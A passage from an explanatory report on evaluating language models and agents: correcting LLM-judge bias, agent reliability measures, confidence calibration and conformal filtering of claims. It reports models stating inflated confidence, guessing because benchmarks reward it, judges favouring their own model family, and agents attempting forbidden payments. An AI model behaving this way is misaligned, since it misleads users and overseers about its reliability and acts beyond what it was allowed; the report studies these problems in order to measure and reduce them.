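*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) derives an equivalent formula for accuracy and concludes that an uncorrected score is unbiased only if the judge is perfect. Judge errors also bias comparisons between two systems. If people prefer system A's output 60% of the time and the judge picks the wrong output 20% of the time, the judge will pick A's output only 56% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2).

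Solving the formula for p gives the correction:

p = (r − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a judge flags 10% of outputs, catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good outputs. The corrected error probability is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 5.9%. Of 1,000 outputs, about 59 are erroneous. The judge catches 53 of them but also flags 47 good ones, so almost half of its flags are mistaken.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Testers have to estimate d and f from outputs that people have also graded. The paper provides a confidence interval that accounts for the extra uncertainty from these estimates, and a way to divide the human grading between good and erroneous outputs that makes the interval as short as possible.

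The extra uncertainty can exceed the uncertainty from the test itself. If people confirm 200 outputs as good and the judge flags 10 of them, f is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2.4% to 9%. Putting those limits into the formula gives corrected error probabilities of 8.7% and 1.2%. Running the judge on another million outputs would not narrow this range.

The correction also fails if the judge behaves differently on the outputs under test than on the graded ones. For example, a judge might be more lenient towards text from its own model family. Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judge models from different companies in some of its tests to reduce this bias. A panel doesn't remove mistakes that all three models share, such as accepting a popular misconception.

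**Prediction-powered inference.** Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 to combine a small number of human labels with a large number of machine labels. For an error probability, the estimate is

(judge's error rate on all outputs) + (average of human label − judge label on the outputs that both graded),

where a label is 1 for an erroneous output and 0 for a good one. Suppose a judge flags 10% of 10,000 outputs, and experts also grade a random 500 of them. The judge flags 52 of the 500, but the experts find only 31 errors. The average difference is −21/500, or −4.2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 5.8%.

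The human labels remove the bias. The machine labels are meant to make the estimate more precise, but in this example they don't. If the judge missed three errors and wrongly flagged 24 good outputs, the margin of error is about 2.1 points either way, the same as with the 500 human labels alone. If the judge missed three errors but wrongly flagged only two good outputs, the margin would be about 1 point, and testers would need roughly 2,300 human labels to match that without the judge.

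In its basic form, the method therefore helps only if the judge disagrees with the experts less often than the system makes errors. This condition is hard to meet when the system is rarely wrong. If a system errs on one output in 1,000, a judge that disagrees with the experts on 1% of outputs makes the estimate worse. Later versions avoid this loss by giving the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative, but they cannot add information that the labels don't contain.

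### Errors in agents' work

An agent completes a task in many steps, such as reading a customer's message, looking up the order and issuing a refund. If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, and any error ruins the task, the chance of failing a 100-step task is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The result changes if the errors cluster. The average error rate of 1% per step could come from an agent that misunderstands one task in 20, gets a fifth of the steps wrong in those tasks, and makes no errors in the rest. Such an agent would complete 95% of its tasks.

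An agent's success rate also depends on whether it can recover from errors. If an agent makes independent errors in 1% of steps, but notices and repairs nine out of ten before they do any damage, only 0.1% of steps contain a lasting error, and it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks. Some errors are harder to repair than others. An agent can usually rerun a failed calculation, but it may not be able to recover money it sent to the wrong account.

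Counting errors per step is difficult. If an agent copies the wrong customer number in the third of 100 steps and then does everything else properly for the wrong customer, a tester could record one error or 98. Counting failed tasks is easier, provided the testers define success precisely.

AutomationBench-AA is a test with 657 office tasks in simulated business applications, and programs check the final state of those applications. Some checks cover objectives, such as updating the right record. Others are guardrails, which cover things the agent must not change. An agent that breaks a guardrail scores zero on the task. Otherwise, it scores the percentage of objectives it completed. This is a sensible way to penalise harmful side effects, but the average score is not a success rate. An average of 70% could mean that the agent scored zero on three tasks in ten and completed the rest, or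 that it completed 70% of the objectives in every task.

An agent can also succeed at a task once and fail the next time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks five times each, and solves 60 every time, 20 three times and 20 never. Its average success rate is 72%, but it solves only 60% of the tasks on all five runs. The lower figure matters more to a company that runs the same 100 tasks every day and cannot check the results.

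The usual name for the chance of succeeding on all of k runs is pass^k. With c successes in n runs of a task, testers estimate it as

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Only one of the 45 possible choices of eight runs contains no failure, so pass⁸ is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience.

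That interpretation is too pessimistic if the agent's true success rate is 80% and the runs are independent, because the chance of eight successes is then 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. The formula gives the right value on average over many sets of ten runs, but the estimate from a single set is very unreliable. Nine successes instead of eight would have given an estimate of 20%, and seven would have given zero. Testers need many more than k runs per task, or an average over many tasks. Artificial Analysis averages over tasks in its AA-AnalystAgent test, running each of 80 data analysis tasks five times to calculate a pass⁵ score.

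A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. For the agent with 8 successes in 10 runs, pass@8 is 100%. The measure is reasonable if something, such as a set of tests for a program, can reliably pick out the successful run. It would be misleading for an agent that sends payments, because the failed runs also move money.

Two successful runs can still differ in ways that matter to the operator. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures whether an agent reaches the same outcome each time, takes similar actions in a similar order, and has similar costs. An agent whose actions vary is harder to audit and can fail in different ways. But consistency alone is not desirable, because an agent that fails the same way every time is also consistent.

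For banks and similar firms, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting how often errors occur, how severe they are, how often the agent recovers and how long it takes to return to a safe state. It also recommends counting the forbidden actions that an agent attempts, including those that other controls block. Testers keep the measures separate and set a minimum for them before the runs begin. If the measures were combined into one score, an agent could offset an occasional unauthorised payment by completing more routine tasks.

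## Calibrating confidence in open-ended outputs

People who use a language model or an agent can rarely check everything it produces. If each output came with a calibrated confidence score, one that matches how often such outputs are right, users could check only the doubtful ones. An image classifier has a fixed list of answers, so developers can correct its softmax scores against labelled examples. A language model's softmax scores apply to the next token, a short piece of text, and don't give the probability that the finished answer is true.

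### Why likely text is not always true

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, and the model assigns these probabilities to the possible answers:

| Text | Probability | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| "6 grams" | 30% | No |
| "4 grams" | 25% | Yes |
| "4 g" | 20% | Yes |
| "4,000 mg" | 15% | Yes |
| "3 grams" | 10% | No |

Suppose a model gives the right answer a total probability of 60%, split across three wordings, but its single most likely text is wrong. A developer could add up the probabilities of those three wordings, but nobody can list every possible wording of a whole paragraph.

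Length also lowers the probability of a text. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole text has a probability of 0.5%, even if every claim in it is true. Averaging over the tokens removes this effect, but it gives the "6" in "6 grams" no more weight than a comma.

A model can assign a high probability to a false statement because many people have written it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites a test in which models reproduced common human misconceptions, and points out that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing.

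### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The easiest confidence score to compute is the average probability of the answer's tokens, which the model calculates anyway. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) tested this score on a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the score's AUROC was 0.72, meaning that a random right answer had a 72% chance of scoring higher than a random wrong one (0.5 is no better than chance). But the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between score and accuracy, was 36%. The written reasoning usually determines the answer before the model outputs it, so the model gives the answer's tokens a probability of almost 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. Many providers also don't release token probabilities.

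Users of any model can ask it to state its confidence as a percentage, which takes only a few extra tokens. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes early tests in which models such as GPT-4 stated too much confidence, possibly because they imitated how people write about confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) still state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does.

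Larger models vary widely in how closely their stated confidence matches their results. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and result, was 0.103 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the models did worse.

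A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models. However, the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. Its actual score was 28% lower. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by the same method, about twice the actual score. By this measure, the volunteer's confidence was more informative than the model's, although one person is a very small sample. The test was multiple-choice, which avoids the problem of different wordings, and it did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon.

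*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 11 models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Subtracting ten points from every stated confidence would therefore worsen calibration on the easiest tasks.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple version in which a model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The shares below are calculated from the published scores on 4,326 short factual questions.

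| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also reduced right answers by 3 to 13 percentage points for each model and needed three model runs instead of one.

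Semantic entropy turns the agreement among many answers into a number. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes three steps: sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other, which a smaller language model can check. If p is the share of answers in a group, then

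semantic entropy = −Σ p · ln p, summed over the groups.

Suppose the chatbot answers the paracetamol question ten times. Six answers mean 4 grams, three mean 6 grams and one means 3 grams. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

If the ten answers are grouped by meaning, their entropy is 0 when they all have the same meaning and 2.30 when they have ten different meanings. Without the grouping, ten different wordings of "4 grams" would also give 2.30, wrongly indicating maximum uncertainty.

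Developers still need labelled examples to find out how often answers with a semantic entropy of 0.90 are right, because semantic entropy is not a probability. It also cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If all ten answers are 6 grams, the entropy is 0 even when 6 grams is wrong.

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the method works without access to token probabilities, but needs repeated runs and the extra model that compares meanings. Ten answers make up to 45 pairs to compare. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) says the method becomes less effective as answers get longer, partly because it treats any two groups of answers as equally different, however close their meanings are.

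### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that estimates whether an answer is right from the numbers the model computes internally. It adds almost no computation, but developers need access to those numbers and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated internal signal of accuracy in models, but it was almost unrelated to the signal behind their stated confidence. When the researchers adjusted the confidence signal to match the accuracy signal, stated confidence became much better calibrated.

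Probes do not always work so well. Damani and colleagues compared several methods on their 7-billion-parameter model after ordinary training to give correct answers. The "other tasks" are six question sets not used in its training.

| Source of the score | AUROC, trained task | ECE, trained task | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 37% | 0.50 | 46% |
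| Token probabilities | 0.72 | 36% | 0.60 | 42% |
| Probe | 0.55 | 10% | 0.53 | 38% |
| Second model trained to predict errors | 0.66 | 7% | 0.58 | 24% |

On the trained task, the probe had a fairly low ECE but was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second model did better, but developers have to train and run it alongside the original. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 37%, the same as if it had always stated 100%, because it was wrong 37% of the time.

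### How training can harm calibration

In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice options were well calibrated before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but less so afterwards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) reprints the comparison and explains why the model was well calibrated before post-training. In pretraining, the loss function penalises a model for assigning low probability to text that actually occurs. If making its probabilities uniformly more or less extreme would reduce the loss, further training would tend to make that change.

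Calibration of this kind does not prevent errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, then by this argument a pretrained model should give false dates for at least about 20% of birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contains an earlier version of the result. Here, "calibrated" describes the probabilities a model assigns to texts, not the confidence it states. A model could avoid errors on obscure birthdays by answering "I don't know" to every question about them, but its text probabilities would then no longer match the training data.

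Post-training could teach models to do this, but reinforcement learning often rewards only right answers. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and saying "I don't know" is rewarded no more than a mistake. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, this kind of training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 40% to 46% on tasks outside the training.

### When guessing pays

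Kalai and colleagues argue that tests of language models also encourage guessing. If a right answer scores 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, an answer with probability q of being right scores q points on average. Guessing therefore has a higher average score than "I don't know" whenever q is above zero. In their 2025 paper, they reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

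Now suppose a wrong answer costs t points. The expected score for answering is q · 1 − (1 − q) · t. Since abstaining scores 0, answering pays if

q − (1 − q) · t > 0, or q > t / (1 + t).

| Cost of a wrong answer, t | Answer only if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

(The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

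The proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. In the 2026 study, the four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

By autumn 2026, some models were much more cautious. In the AA-Omniscience results given earlier, Gemini 4 Argon was right on 48% of questions and wrong on 2%. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, it would score about 30 points per 100 questions, while Claude Opus 5.5 would score about −88. The models were told to answer only when confident, but they were not told of a 9-point penalty, so the results do not show how they would respond to one.

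### Replies to the argument

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about incentives and adds that judge models make the problem worse. If a judge mistakes 10% of wrong answers for right ones, a penalty of 1 for wrong answers means that guessing raises the expected score when confidence is above 44%, instead of 50%. The paper also argues that fundamental limits guarantee some rate of hallucination, whereas OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls hallucinations avoidable because models can abstain. The two positions are partly compatible, since a model that must answer every question will make errors, while one that may abstain can avoid them only by leaving questions unanswered.

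*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) presents a more serious challenge. It tested the proposal on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line included, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording of the instructions and not to the stakes.

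Moon also gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was right and asked whether to give it or abstain. Even then, the threshold had almost no effect on their choices. Poor estimates of their own accuracy can't be the only problem, since the models only had to compare two numbers. The larger models in the 2026 study did respond to the threshold, so Moon's result may not apply to them. But it does show that a high abstention rate is not evidence that a model's choices depend on how bad an error would be.

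Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty in ordinary conversation. A model that performs well when told the penalty may still misjudge the stakes when a patient just asks about a dose.

### Training for calibration

Damani and colleagues changed the reward instead of the test. Their model gives an answer and a confidence c, and receives

reward = r − (c − r)²,

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one given with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

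If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence c equals p. Since p² increases with p, the model also has an incentive to choose the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty can remove this second incentive. With that penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would receive −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would receive 0.

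On the training task, this reward reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 37% to 3%, while accuracy barely changed (62.1% instead of 63.0%). On the other tasks, the ECE was 21%, compared with 46% after ordinary training.

Developers can also reward abstention directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward sets the trade-off between wrong answers and abstentions, so a developer has to decide in advance how bad an error is.

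A third option is to train a separate companion model to estimate confidence, as in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026). On versions of the main model from other stages of training, the companion had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89 and an ECE of 9% to 12%. This transfer is useful for developers who update a model often, although the companion worked less consistently with some models trained by other methods.

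### Removing doubtful claims

Conformal prediction gives a classifier's user a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A set of all possible essays would be useless, so Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove doubtful claims from a single answer instead:

1. A language model splits each answer in a calibration set into claims, and people mark each claim true or false.
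2. A scoring method rates each claim, for example by how many of five further answers to the same question contain it.
3. For each calibration answer, developers find the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim.
4. They sort these cut-offs and choose one high enough for the target share of answers, with the same small correction for sample size as for classifiers.
5. In use, the system deletes all claims that score below the chosen cut-off and joins the rest into a new answer.

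If new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, the method guarantees that

P(at least one remaining claim is false) ≤ α,

where α is the permitted error rate, such as 10%. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) sets out the same guarantee. As with classifiers, the guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but the system then deletes more true claims.

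Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three sources. For short biographies, it raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%, but removed about half of the claims. For questions people had typed into a search engine, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, it raised the share by a similar amount and removed about 10% of the claims.

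Deleting claims can make an answer less safe. Suppose the chatbot's earlier answer about paracetamol receives these scores:

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| It relieves pain | 0.98 | Yes |
| It lowers fever | 0.97 | Yes |
| An adult can take 1 gram at a time | 0.90 | Yes |
| Doses must be at least four hours apart | 0.85 | Yes |
| The daily limit is 6 grams | 0.60 | No |

A cut-off of 0.88 removes the false limit but also the true minimum interval, and the method cannot add the correct limit. The remaining answer contains no false claims and meets the guarantee, but it includes the dose of 1 gram at a time without how often to take it.

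An empty answer also counts as correct under the guarantee. If 90 of 100 filtered answers contain no false claim but 40 of those are empty, 10 of the 60 non-empty answers contain a false claim, or 17%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that empty answers made the method much less useful at strict targets, even when the models had reference texts sufficient to answer the questions. They therefore recommend also reporting the share of answers that are not empty and the share of those that are free of errors.

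They then tested the method on answers that differed from the calibration data. When a cut-off calibrated on GPT-4's claims was applied to another model's answers, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially for mathematics. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones made the share fall sharply. Adding similar false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

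Even changing a model's settings after calibration can break the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models while varying their temperature, which controls how random their answers are, and their quantization, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory. Tests at the calibration settings substantially overstated how reliable the models were under other settings. A company that switches to a cheaper, quantized version of a model therefore has to recalibrate.

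The method also assumes that an answer is correct if each remaining claim is correct. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) examines reasoning, where this assumption is doubtful. If the filter deletes the second of four steps in a calculation, the other three can be true without justifying the result.

### Obstacles to reliable confidence scores

Calibration is hard to measure when the list of accepted answers is incomplete. Suppose a model states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, but the list omits the wording of one in ten of its right answers. Its measured accuracy is then 81%, and it appears overconfident by nine percentage points. The effect can be large in practice. Moon labelled 300 replies, with an instance of Claude as a second rater. A judge model and a program that matched answers against a list had disagreed on 60 of them. The judge agreed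 with the final labels on 87% of these 60, and the program on 10%. Some of Moon's conclusions about the models' confidence changed with the grader.

A single score for a long answer is ambiguous, because it can refer to each claim or to the whole answer. If each of 20 claims has a 95% chance of being true and errors are independent, the calibrated scores are 95% for each claim and 36% for the whole answer. Users can see which claims to check only if each claim has its own score.

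For agents, the timing of the score matters too, because an agent may send a payment to the wrong account before the score becomes informative. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) cites one study that found agents overconfident and another in which signs of uncertainty predicted the outcome only near the end of a task.

Calibration often fails to carry over to new kinds of questions. Moon calibrated a confidence score on general trivia and used a separate program to apply the 75% threshold. On another collection of questions, many of them about obscure subjects, this method did worse than giving the model the option to abstain. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) had more success with a learned correction, which reduced the ECE by an average of 14 percentage points on question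 sets it had not learned from. The AUROC hardly changed, so the corrected scores were closer to the true accuracy but no better at picking out the wrong answers. The correction also carried over less well when it was learned on the collection with obscure subjects and applied to other sets, or learned on other sets and applied to that collection.

Confidence estimates become less reliable when the task changes more. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes worked reasonably well on new questions from the same field, but not consistently when they moved from factual knowledge to mathematics. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable benefit when moving between factual recall, logic and mathematics. Training on confidence helps more. *CALIBER* improved calibration on science and trivia questions after training on mathematics,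 but it treats a set of short, difficult factual questions as a separate, more extreme case. A hospital therefore can't rely on a chatbot's calibration on trivia or mathematics. It has to grade a sample of the chatbot's answers to its own patients' questions and compare the grades with the confidence scores.
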